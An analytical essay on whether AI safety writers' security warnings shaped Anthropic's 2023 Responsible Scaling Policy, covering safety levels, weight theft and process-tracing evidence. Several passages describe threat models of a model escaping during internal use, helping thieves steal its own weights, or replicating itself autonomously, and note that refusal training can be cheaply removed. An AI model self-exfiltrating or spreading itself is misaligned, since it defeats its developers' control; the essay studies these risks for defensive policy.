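# Did AI safety community warnings about security shape the 2023 scaling policies of frontier AI developers?

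## What did Anthropic promise on security in 2023, and how can its sources be traced?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a set of public commitments by Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Its first version took effect on 19 September 2023. The RSP is a scaling policy, which is a developer's published statement of the protections it needs before it builds or releases more capable models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

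Much of the RSP concerns computer security, including who may access a model's files, which attackers the company has to keep out, and what happens to the training schedule if it cannot. For several years before 2023, people worried about catastrophic risk from AI, including a few who worked at the companies, had been writing that the companies' security was too weak. To judge fairly whether their warnings shaped the policies, we have to start with the exact promises and some idea of what evidence of influence would look like.

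### Model weights and the people who worried about them

A model such as Claude is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A fairly ordinary program then combines the weights with what the user types to produce a reply. The file is extremely expensive to make but cheap to copy. Some developers give theirs away as open-weight models, which Stephen Casper describes in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* as models whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access to the running model.

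Someone who steals a model's weights leaves behind the safeguards that sit outside them, such as the filters that scan for harmful requests and the staff who close abusive accounts. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but the thief can undo that with a little more training, known as fine-tuning. Anthropic (2023) conceded in the RSP that an attacker could almost certainly remove its own refusal training for less than 1% of the original cost of training. The security specialist Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reported doing this to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. The result did little harm because Llama 2 was not very capable, but the method does not depend on the model being weak.

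Ladish belongs to the AI safety community, a group of researchers, funders and writers who worked on catastrophic risk from AI before it was a mainstream concern. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and they published much of their security writing on its discussion site, the EA Forum. The short reading list on the forum's *Information security* page consists of a 2019 essay by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser on security careers, a podcast interview from the same year with the security expert Bruce Schneier, and a May 2022 essay by Ladish and Lennart Heim.

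This community has no clear boundary, but ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, falls inside the definition. Anthropic thanks ARC Evals on the first page of the RSP, but this doesn't establish that the community's warnings about security shaped the policy. Advice on how to build a scaling policy is different from an essay about hackers, and Anthropic could have used that advice whether or not the essays influenced it.

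A person can also belong to both the safety community and a company's staff. Ladish recalled that when he wrote the 2022 essay, he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team, and both were part-time. On his website, Ladish says he helped build the company's information security program through his own consulting firm, Gordian. His essay was therefore both a community warning and an insider's opinion, so counting community and staff influence separately would count him twice. However, he left Anthropic in 2022, before the RSP came out. By February 2024, he estimated, the team had a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google. Anything in the RSP that an experienced corporate security team would have written anyway could easily have come from that team rather than from community warnings.

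### What the policy required

Anthropic limited the RSP to catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It divided these into deployment risks, which come from people using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Deployment risks include a customer who talks Claude into giving weapons advice. Containment risks include a terrorist group with a stolen copy, or a model that escapes by itself during internal use.

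Anthropic promised to have deployment measures ready before it deploys a model, inside the company or outside, and containment measures ready before it trains the model, since a thief can steal the model file as soon as it exists.

The protection Anthropic must have in place depends on the AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of measures required once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories should handle dangerous germs.

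| Level | What the model can do | Whom security must keep out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe (a chess program) | No requirement |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use (Claude 2) | Opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers; states only face "significant expense" |
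| ASL-4 (an early guess) | Is the main source of national security risk in some field, or can spread by itself in the real world, or would greatly boost a hostile AI program | States, even with help from employees and from the model |

In September 2023 Anthropic placed all its own models at ASL-2 and said that possessing them posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It nonetheless promised to treat the weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, and to run a program against insider threat, the risk that an employee or contractor with legitimate access steals or leaks the weights. An appendix adds common security measures: reviews of suppliers, visitor logs, regular staff training, disk encryption, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and a network divided so that one break-in does not expose everything. It also includes a measure more particular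 to AI, which is to watch for customers who send huge numbers of queries to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

ASL-3 is the level at which theft of a model could lead to catastrophe. For this level, Anthropic promised defences that would make a successful theft by non-state attackers "unlikely" and would force even the most advanced attackers, such as states, to incur "significant expense". The appendix specifies a strict inventory of all software in use, hardware from security-minded makers, searches of the premises for intrusions, and a central store for the weights, which staff reach through managed interfaces and cannot download directly. It also specifies approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, a standing internal team that attacks the company's own systems, and decoys to help reveal intruders. Anthropic also promised to restrict knowledge of its training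 techniques to staff who need it, because a rival who learned them would not need the weights.

A footnote narrows the ASL-3 promise by defining "non-state attackers" to include hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, but exclude about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic left defence against those groups, and against states themselves, to higher levels. It also did not specify what probability counted as "unlikely" or how much money counted as "significant expense", so an outsider reading the RSP could not have told whether a particular defence met the standard.

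Anthropic only sketched the ASL-4 standard and warned that it would probably change a lot. The sketch set a far higher bar, under which theft should be prohibitively costly for states even if a significant number of employees, and the model itself, help the thieves. Anthropic mentioned meeting it with guarded rooms like those intelligence agencies use, software protection fit for top-secret material, and outside audits. It expected to need new security research and several years of planning. It did firmly commit to defining ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

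The levels have force because Anthropic promised to pause training if its ability to build stronger models outruns its ability to protect them, and not to resume until the protection catches up. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Two provisions weaken the promise. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. And in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were racing towards imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

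### A worked example: help with a bioweapon

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2 with sixteen times the effective compute, a measure that accounts for both computing power and better training methods. The RSP requires tests for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, here at 4x and 16x, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. At the 4x check, testers find that the model helps with building a biological weapon in ways that search engines and textbooks do not, reliably enough to trigger the ASL-3 alarm.

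Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger early, with a buffer of about six times in effective compute before the danger is real. A model that narrowly avoids triggering the tests at one check can be at most four times past the trigger point by the next, which leaves a safety margin of 1.5 times.

If the ASL-3 containment measures already exist, the company makes sure they are active and continues training. If not, it stops training while staff assess how much risk the model presents. If they conclude that the test was too cautious and the model is far from being able to help a terrorist, they write new tests, amend the RSP through the formal process, and only then resume training. If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays stopped until the ASL-3 security is in place and the company has written its definition of ASL-4.

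If a model has already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights, and the chief executive and the head of information security meet to decide whether to delete them. If earlier tests missed the dangerous ability and it turns up in a model already on sale, Anthropic halts deployment to new customers and checks whether existing uses pose an emergency.

None of this yet permits release. Before an ASL-3 model goes to customers, world-class specialists must spend long hours trying to get dangerous help from it with all the safeguards on, and fail. This tests what a customer could get from the model, while the containment tests assess what it could do for a thief who had removed the safeguards.

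The example is simpler than the situation was in 2023. Anthropic's procedure for responding to a worrying test result was much more complete than the tests themselves. The company was still developing its bioweapons tests with outside experts, called such tests fundamentally difficult, and acknowledged disagreement about which threats to test for.

### Whom Anthropic credited

Anthropic says on the first page of the RSP that its commitments are in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals were developing, and of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. It also thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic credits ARC Evals as the originator of a broader framework "which inspired our approach".

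Anthropic also credits sources for particular passages. It describes its ASL-2 security measures as a superset of the voluntary commitments that it and other companies made at the White House in July 2023. For the security appendix, it credits a forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research institute, Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, and others. It developed the ASL-3 measures in consultation with them and promised to publish a fuller list once the report was out. The last page of the RSP also links to Anthropic's post *Frontier model security*. In that post, the company reported that it was already implementing two-party controls, as well as SSDF and SLSA, two published standards for keeping tampered code out of software.

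Neither the 2019 essay nor the 2022 essay is on the list, and nor is any other community essay on security.

The credits are more informative if we ask what each one is for. A security policy of this kind has three parts, which can have different origins: priority, the judgement that security matters a great deal; structure, the rule that security must rise with a model's capabilities; and controls, the specific measures. For example, ASL-3 requires several people to approve sensitive actions on the weights. The judgement that theft of the weights could lead to catastrophe is priority, the rule that the requirement takes effect at ASL-3, before training, is structure, and the approval by several people is a control. A company can easily have some of these without the others. A bank takes security very seriously and has many controls, but it has no rule that ties them to how capable its software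 is.

Sorted this way, Anthropic credits ARC Evals mostly for the policy's structure and RAND researchers for its security controls. The White House commitments supply part of the baseline at ASL-2. Anthropic credits nobody for the decision to make security a priority. It argues directly that the weights should be guarded because a stolen ASL-3 model would bring a significant risk of catastrophe. The essays could have had the most influence on this decision, but an ordinary business motive also fits well. Weights are valuable property, and at ASL-2 the company guards them as property while denying that their theft would be dangerous.

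### Kinds of evidence and how far each can go

Political scientists use the term "process tracing" for this kind of investigation of a single case. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts clues by how they would affect a hypothesis and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze".

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing doesn't confirm it. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon, so he remains under suspicion, whereas a suspect who could not have struck the blow would be ruled out. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, while failing one weakens it only modestly. On the night of the crime, someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in his curry. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry, which confirms that the plot began there. Most clues are weaker than either kind and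 only make a hypothesis somewhat more or less likely. Collier calls these straws in the wind. A doubly decisive clue confirms one hypothesis and eliminates all others, but such clues are rare in social science. How a clue is classified also depends on what the investigator already believes. Straker had a surgical knife on him, which is a smoking gun if the investigator thinks it extraordinary for a trainer to carry one, and a straw in the wind if the investigator thinks it a bit odd.

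A warning can have shaped the RSP only if it came first. This is a hoop test, which is more useful for ruling sources out than for confirming their influence. The essays of 2019 and 2022 pass easily, but so do decades of writing on computer security by people who never considered AI catastrophe. In a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR dates the first formulation of what companies should promise to early 2023, so nothing that appeared later that year can have inspired it.

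Because Ladish was on Anthropic's security team, the ideas in his essay had a route into the company, which a hypothesis of influence requires. His employment record cannot show whether he persuaded anyone of them, or how much of any influence remained after he left.

Explicit credit is the closest thing to conclusive evidence of influence. Anthropic would be unlikely to write that ARC Evals' framework inspired its approach if it had not. But acknowledgements are partly a courtesy, and people more readily thank recent collaborators than credit something they read years ago. Acknowledgements also cover only what they name. Anthropic's thanks to the RAND authors are evidence about the controls, but not about why Anthropic wanted a security appendix.

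Matching wording can be nearly worthless or very strong, depending on how odd the match is. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, gives the underlying reason. Different causes may produce the same general kind of event, but they tend to leave different detailed features in it, and a feature that only one hypothesis predicts is evidence for that hypothesis. In terms of odds, one multiplies the prior odds of influence by the ratio

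P(feature, if there was influence) / P(feature, if there was none).

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the RSP's request for strong passwords had a 95% chance of appearing with or without the essays, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the match would not be evidence of influence. An unusual clause with a 30% chance of appearing under influence and a 3% chance otherwise would raise the odds of influence tenfold. Even then, the two texts may share a source. If a community writer and Anthropic both recommend SLSA, the likely reason is that SLSA is a well-known standard.

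That last point is an example of earlier independent precedent, which supports the rival explanations. If an industry standard included a control before any community writer recommended it, Anthropic did not need the community to find it. The community may still have influenced Anthropic, because an essay can give a company a reason to adopt a control that a standard already contains. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted a correction from the political scientist Sherry Zaks that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. They can also operate side by side, or one can include another.

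Comparison with other companies is the closest we can get to testing what would have happened without the warnings. If developers with few ties to the community adopted the same provisions for their own reasons, the warnings look less necessary. Wang discusses this approach and notes that, in practice, one can nearly always find some relevant difference between two cases. The cases here are also not independent. Anthropic published its policy hoping that other companies would adopt it, so a resemblance in a later policy may only reflect Anthropic's influence.

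### Why a missing citation settles little

The absence of citations to community essays on security in the RSP doesn't by itself show that the essays had no influence. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) advises first asking how the people involved decide whether to leave traces. Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only if those people would have had reason to leave that evidence if the hypothesis were true.

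Anthropic's drafters had little reason to cite a forum post. They were writing a public commitment that they hoped would be useful to policymakers and other companies, so it made sense to name partners and governments. An essay urging people to care more about security offers no table to copy or test to adopt, so the policy may have no sentence that would call for a citation. But the drafters linked freely to other sources, including the Wikipedia article on biosafety levels, and could have linked to a forum post too. The lack of such a link is therefore very weak evidence against direct borrowing.

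Studies of how research reaches governments suggest that ideas often spread without being cited. Carol Weiss, a sociologist of policy, argued in the 1970s that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*. Weiss called this the enlightenment function of research. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Learning more about how research-based knowledge gets used* points to channels such as policy networks and conversations with colleagues. If the same holds in a company, someone who read the 2019 essay might have forgotten it by 2023 and still think it obvious that spies will try to steal the weights. Bad ideas spread this way as readily as good ones, as AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* notes in summarizing Weiss, so finding that an idea spread this way doesn't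 show whether it was right.

Evidence could still refute a claim of influence that requires no citation, shared wording or borrowed controls. According to TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing for people who evaluate university programs in England, unavailable evidence limits how confident one may be, while contrary evidence requires a change in the hypothesis, and the bigger the change, the more the new version needs fresh tests. Anthropic's drafts and internal messages from 2023 are not public, which is a reason for modest confidence in any account. Contrary evidence could include a drafter's statement that the concern came from elsewhere, a company security plan older than the essays, or a policy that left out what the essays pressed for. Someone who first claims that the essays gave Anthropic its controls, and then claims only that they gave it its sense of urgency, has made a large change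 and needs a new test. The obvious test is to compare what the essays asked for with what the RSP promised.

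## What had community writers warned, and did the policy repeat it?

The earliest of the community's warnings, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), was partly a job advertisement. In it, Zabel and Muehlhauser urged people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCR) to train in computer security. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which had been looking for a full-time security expert without success since February 2018.

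They expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects to steal AI-related intellectual property. A malicious or incautious group might steal very powerful AI from a more careful one and be the first to use it. Theft could also worsen races between AI projects and leave less time for safety research. In a footnote, they explain that even a comfortable lead would not solve this, because a company's leaders will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

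They proposed that more people become security specialists. They guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 such specialists at the time, and thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 ten years later. They suggested learning the trade at Google or another large technology company, or perhaps at an agency such as the NSA. They did not ask the AI companies to adopt any policy.

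One reader replied that the essay had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the next Tuesday. Another wrote that many security people they knew thought the community was wrong about catastrophic risk. This is one person's impression, but it bears on the policy's origins. If that view was typical in the field, a security chief hired from industry would have brought Anthropic many security controls but had little reason to write about catastrophe.

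Three years later, Ladish, who was still at Anthropic, wrote an explicit sequel with Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, they argued that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely would take an extraordinary security effort.

Ladish and Heim argued that states would come to see AGI as strategically important, since armies and intelligence agencies can read the same arguments that had persuaded the AI safety community. Even before that, AI models would be worth stealing for military or commercial reasons. The models would also be hard to defend because so many people and so much software are involved. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and each developer of such a system has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The Linux kernel,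 one of many components such a system runs on, has over 20 million lines of code. Ladish and Heim thought that keeping ordinary criminals out was difficult but not extraordinarily so, while keeping a state out was extremely difficult.

They backed this up with recent break-ins. The Israeli firm NSO Group sold governments an attack that took full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. At the other extreme, a few people, probably teenagers, took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates in 2020 by manipulating Twitter employees. In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the AI chip maker NVIDIA, and teenagers may have been behind that too.

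Ladish and Heim wanted companies to start building secure systems immediately, because security is hard to add later. They named a few controls, such as up-to-date devices, end-to-end encryption, strong multi-factor authentication, staff training and background checks. But they said they cared more about awareness of the threat and investment in secure infrastructure than about "any specific control", so in the terms used earlier, they were arguing for priority and leaving the controls to others.

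### What readers of the 2022 essay doubted

Several readers agreed about the problem but doubted that the proposed solution would work. One, who had worked at two of the largest American technology companies, pointed out that even the NSA and the CIA had not managed to keep out moles. This reader thought a truly secure developer would design, build and run its own hardware, give no individual full control of any machine, and require more people to approve a change than there might plausibly be moles. These measures are expensive and slow, so a careful company that adopted them might fall behind a careless one.

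Another reader thought that companies could keep out most attackers, but that a well-resourced state would always find a way to the source code through insiders or suppliers, so the world would also need treaties or deterrence. One author replied that this was an open question. The author agreed that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company could not keep out a great power, but thought that one making an extraordinary effort perhaps could. The author called this an untested hypothesis well worth testing, because many strategies for making AI safe stop working if nobody can protect the systems.

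A different objection was that espionage hardly matters. The commenter agreed that stopping state hackers is extremely hard, but thought that researchers get very little of the research that advances AI by spying on each other. In an edit, the commenter added that misaligned AIs obviously should not leak. The comment shows no reply from the essay's co-authors. Elsewhere, someone asked which secrets were worth keeping, given that most AI research was public and outsiders soon copied the rest. One co-author conceded that leading companies published a lot, but saw the norms changing. OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2's weights in 2019 was an early sign.

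The objection about espionage was fair in 2022, since Ladish and Heim wrote about stolen intellectual property and source code in general and did not single out the weights. It is much weaker against the RSP, which is mainly about the weights. A rival can read a paper or reinvent a method, but the only way to get comparable weights without stealing them is to pay for a comparable training run. The objection does apply to Anthropic's promise to restrict knowledge of its training techniques, though its strength there depends on how much the companies still publish.

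Readers also discussed whether the risk of theft would deter companies from spending a billion dollars on a model. One expected companies to buy insurance, as film studios might for films that anyone can copy. Another replied that nobody will sell insurance against existential risk. Anthropic's step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 depends on the same distinction between commercial loss and catastrophic harm.

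### Two texts from 2023

By 2023 the subject was getting more attention within the community. In April, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization whose largest funder is Open Philanthropy, added information security to its list of priority careers. Its announcement, *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), linked to the 2019 essay for further reading.

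*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) was published on 31 July, seven weeks before the RSP took effect. In this interview, Karnofsky listed security as one of four things that would most help with AI risk. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped design the RSP, and he reminded listeners that he is married to Anthropic's president. He had already written essays on what governments and AI companies could do. In February his main advice to governments, as the host Rob Wiblin summarized it, was not to commit to any particular set of rules yet. Wiblin skipped the essay on companies because Karnofsky's thinking had changed since then and he planned to work on the question in the coming months.

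Karnofsky discussed weights specifically, and the risk that states might steal a model and retrain it. He also thought imperfect security was worth having. If theft takes more time, more money and a greater willingness to be caught, thieves may fail or be delayed by months, and a few months could matter a great deal once AI is improving quickly. As remedies, he discussed hiring more security staff years before they are needed and requiring government licences for very large training runs. If a licence had only one requirement, he would make it information security. He added that governments should arguably treat every AI model as top secret, using air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

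The other text, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), reports a survey conducted between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI companies with the stated aim of building AGI or at firms doing similar research. Most of the survey's authors, Heim among them, belonged to GovAI.

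| Security practice | Mean agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Plans for responding to security incidents | 1.7 |
| Protection against espionage | 1.6 |
| Following security standards | 1.5 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 1.5 |
| Dual control (two people for critical actions) | 1.4 |
| "Military-grade" security, in proportion to model capabilities | 1.4 |

These numbers are close to the average for all 50 statements, which was 1.39, so the experts supported dual control and military-grade security about as much as everything else on the list. The experts disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording was part of the reason, since people find it easier to agree that a company should guard against espionage than to agree on what it should spend. They also chose the sample themselves, looking for people with a record in AGI safety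 and governance, and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they knew. The survey is good evidence of what this small field, including many people inside the companies, would accept in the spring of 2023, but it doesn't show where they got their views.

### Comparing the warnings with the policy

| Text | Theft as a catastrophic risk | States as attackers | Security as a condition for training | Named controls |
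| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zabel and Muehlhauser | Yes, for AI technology in general | Yes | No | None for companies to adopt |
| Ladish and Heim | Yes, for AI technology in general | Yes, the main concern | No | A few basics |
| Schuett and colleagues | Not a separate security item | Espionage; intelligence agencies as the eventual benchmark | Pausing and security in separate statements | Several, in general terms |
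| Wiblin and Harris (Karnofsky) | Yes, for weights | Yes | Only through a government licence | Top-secret treatment, air-gapped networks |
| Anthropic | Yes, for weights, from ASL-3 | Only slowed at ASL-3; kept out in the ASL-4 sketch | Yes | Many, in an appendix |

The policy matches the warnings most closely on theft. In its RSP, Anthropic worried about an ASL-3 model in the hands of "a malicious or careless actor". In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser had worried about "malicious or incautious actors", and in 2022 Ladish and Heim used two similar pairs of adjectives. A corporate security team doesn't normally care whether a thief is careless, because carelessness is only a problem if the stolen thing is dangerous in itself, as the community believed powerful AI would be. This makes the phrase a better clue to the community's influence than a shared recommendation of strong passwords would be.

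The phrase is still weak evidence that Anthropic's drafters had either essay in mind. By 2023 the idea was common in the community, and people at Anthropic could have held it without reading anything about security. Carelessness is also an obvious worry in biosafety, from which Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels. The phrase points to the community's general view of AI risk, but we can't tell from it which text, if any, passed that view on.

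Anthropic also gave different reasons for fearing theft. The essayists worried most about a thief using stolen technology to get ahead in building AGI. At ASL-3, Anthropic worried mainly about weapons, and saw only a small chance that a stolen model would survive and spread by itself. The essayists' concern appears at ASL-4, where one suggested criterion is that the weights would be a "massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Both essays also stress the fear that theft will make races worse, but Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for its security measures.

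The essayists and Anthropic both named states as attackers, but Anthropic's firm commitments fell short of what the essayists wanted. The ASL-3 commitment to make theft expensive for states does fit Karnofsky's point that partial security is worth having. The ASL-4 sketch is closer to what the essayists asked for, and it uses the same benchmark as Karnofsky, the protection of top-secret information. He thought governments should arguably require that standard already, whereas Anthropic reserved it for models it had not yet built. Any American who wants very strong security is likely to think of the top-secret standard, so the shared benchmark is weak evidence of influence at most.

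The warnings and the policy differ most on training. Neither essay contains anything like Anthropic's promise to stop training a model until it can protect the weights. Karnofsky's licence comes closest, since a company would need adequate security before a large training run, but the government would impose the condition. In the same interview, Wiblin, playing devil's advocate, suggested that companies that can't secure their models should just not train them. Karnofsky answered that this was not much of a plan "unless we get everyone in the world to agree with that forever". Anthropic's promise is milder and compatible with that answer, because the pause ends when the security is ready. Still, it is striking that two people this well connected discussed security and training at length so soon before the RSP appeared without mentioning a company pausing under its own rule. Perhaps Karnofsky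 knew of the idea and left it for later, but Anthropic can't have got it from this interview.

The survey contains both parts of the promise. The experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities (1.6), and that security should be proportional to capabilities. Schuett and colleagues didn't connect the two, and noted that it was still an open question exactly what a company should do after detecting a dangerous capability.

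The essays' controls match the RSP's only where almost any security guide's would. Anthropic promised staff training, frequent software updates and security keys, which resemble the advice of 2022. Its appendix doesn't mention background checks or end-to-end encryption, which the 2022 essay does. The essays don't mention the appendix's limits on how many queries each set of credentials can make, its restriction of staff devices to approved software, or its external certification under SOC 2, a common auditing standard for service companies. Zabel and Muehlhauser had mentioned cryptographic methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, that might let AI projects prove things to one another without revealing secrets, but Anthropic promised nothing similar.

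The most detailed security advice connected with the 2022 essay is in the comments, from the reader who had worked at two large technology companies. The reader's rule that several people must approve a change resembles Anthropic's multi-party controls at ASL-3, and the reader's worry about several moles resembles the ASL-4 sketch, which considers thieves helped by many employees. But the reader was describing an ideal based partly on industry experience, and Anthropic could have learned the same practices directly from the industry.

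The survey's list overlaps more with the RSP. Anthropic promised incident response, multi-party control and adherence to standards. At ASL-3, it also promised a process for sharing information about national security threats with other developers. The overlap proves little about who influenced whom, because Schuett and colleagues compiled their statements from what the companies were already doing or planning, published proposals, and conversations with experts. Some of the items may well have originated at the companies.

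### Did anyone propose graded levels before ARC Evals?

None of these texts proposed graded security levels before ARC Evals began formulating its own design in early 2023. These are only a few prominent texts, though, and someone may have suggested the idea somewhere less visible.

There are hints that the policy repeated the warnings. Ladish and Heim expected the need for security to grow as more persistent and sophisticated attackers took an interest in AGI companies, and they distinguished ordinary criminals from states. Anthropic's levels follow a similar progression, but security professionals generally rank attackers by their resources. Unlike the essay, the RSP uses a test of the model to decide when the company must move up a level.

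The closest thing to a predecessor is the survey's statement on military-grade security. Schuett and colleagues asked whether security should be proportional to the capabilities of a company's models, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies". Like the RSP, this ties security to capability, and its highest level of security is much the same as in the ASL-4 sketch. But it doesn't define separate levels or any consequence for a company that falls behind. It also came too late to be the origin of the idea, because when the survey opened on 26 April 2023, Schuett and colleagues already knew that ARC, the parent of ARC Evals, was developing a standard on dangerous-capability tests for leading AI companies. The survey also asked whether outside scrutiny should grow in proportion to capabilities, which suggests that scaling precautions to capability was a familiar idea in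 this circle by that spring, though it doesn't show who had the idea first.

### How much it matters that the essays came first

At least a few employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had seen the argument before the essays were published. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked staff at OpenAI, among others, for comments on their draft. Ladish and Heim thanked Ben Mann, the other part-time member of Anthropic's security team. The argument could therefore have reached the policies' drafters even if they never read it on a forum.

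The same acknowledgements show how few people were involved. Ladish commented on the 2019 essay and co-wrote the next one. Muehlhauser and Markus Anderljung commented on that one, and Anderljung then worked on the survey with Heim. Karnofsky had helped to run the funder where Zabel and Muehlhauser worked. The four texts are therefore closer to one four-year conversation among people who read each other's drafts than to four independent warnings.

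Other possible causes also preceded the policy. The break-ins that Ladish and Heim described had been in the news, and a competent head of security could have drawn the same lesson without their warning. Ladish and Heim also put total investment in AI companies at $216.6 billion, which was reason enough to expect theft whether or not one believed in AGI.

The warning about theft by states was available from June 2019, but no developer published a scaling policy for more than four years, so the warning alone can't explain why the policies appeared in late 2023. According to Schuett and colleagues, by May 2023 companies had released several powerful systems within a few months, and the prospect of AGI had moved from the fringe into public and political debate over the same period. The essays could still have affected what went into the policies once the companies had other reasons to write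 them, which fits the dates better than the claim that the essays prompted the policies.

It also fits Karnofsky's own assessment. He told Wiblin that part of him thought the community had "kind of screwed up by not emphasising security more". He could easily imagine a world in which its members had been "screaming" about the problem for ten years and the companies' security teams were full of people who shared their concerns. He wasn't sure that world would be better, since fewer people might have worked on alignment. He was well placed to know how much the community had warned about security, and as a member he had no obvious motive to understate it. If he was right, the community had a clear argument about security by 2019 but mostly discussed other things for the next four years.

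## Who devised the rule that security must rise with a model's capabilities?

The rule grew out of ARC Evals' work testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which was separate from the security essays. Anyone who runs such tests soon has to decide what a company should do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and an RSP sets that out in advance. It has to cover security because a company's other safeguards don't stop someone who has a copy of the weights.

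ARC Evals explained the general design on 26 September 2023 in a post now listed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Although the post came a week after Anthropic's RSP took effect, Anthropic had already credited ARC Evals with inspiring its policy.

### Security in ARC Evals' design

ARC Evals defined an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. It gave two examples, which it described as best guesses for illustration. Both require the developer to keep the model's weights from getting out.

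In one example, a language model can walk a would-be terrorist through the lab work for making a bioweapon. The developer must then ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get this help from the model, and must have security strong enough to be confident that nobody malicious could steal the weights. If it can't prevent this use, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and develop no more models with this ability until its security is good enough. As ARC Evals summarized it, a developer needs strong security before it can safely build such a model, and needs monitoring and restrictions to deploy it.

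The summary is a little stricter than the detailed instructions, which cover a developer that has already built a dangerous model and must avoid building more. ARC Evals probably couldn't have avoided this, because developers often learn what a model can do only by training it. Anthropic addressed this problem by setting its tests to trigger early.

ARC Evals was also inconsistent about which attackers security must keep out. It first mentioned malicious actors in general, but then said that a developer could continue deploying such models if it could prevent harmful use and "ensure security against theft from terrorists". This lower standard is close to ASL-3, which is meant mainly to stop non-state attackers.

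The other example is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems in the outside world. ARC Evals imagined computer worms that trick people as well as exploit software flaws, and that might grow to millions of copies. Until society has a way to shut such systems down, the developer needs very good security to stop anyone, possibly including the model itself, from stealing the weights. If the ability appears before the security is ready, the developer could confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

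These examples match Anthropic's two criteria for ASL-3, catastrophic misuse and low-level autonomy. The match alone is weak evidence, because ARC Evals had advised Anthropic and could have picked its examples with the finished RSP in mind. But the concern with autonomy is older than either document. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reported in May that, before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, ARC Evals had tested whether they could spread by themselves. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals particularly for its expertise on evaluations of autonomous capabilities. The autonomy criterion therefore very probably came from ARC Evals, or at least from its work with Anthropic.

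ARC Evals also wrote a companion guide to the key components of a good RSP, with sample language for each. In brief, they are:

- limits, the test results that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections, the measures needed to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs
- response, including whether the developer is prepared to pause
- accountability, the means of checking that the developer keeps its commitments

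This summary lists security as one of the protections, alongside refusing harmful requests and alignment research, rather than under its own heading. The limits and the response make it binding, because a developer that reaches a limit without good enough security has to stop, whatever its managers think of the threat from hackers at the time.

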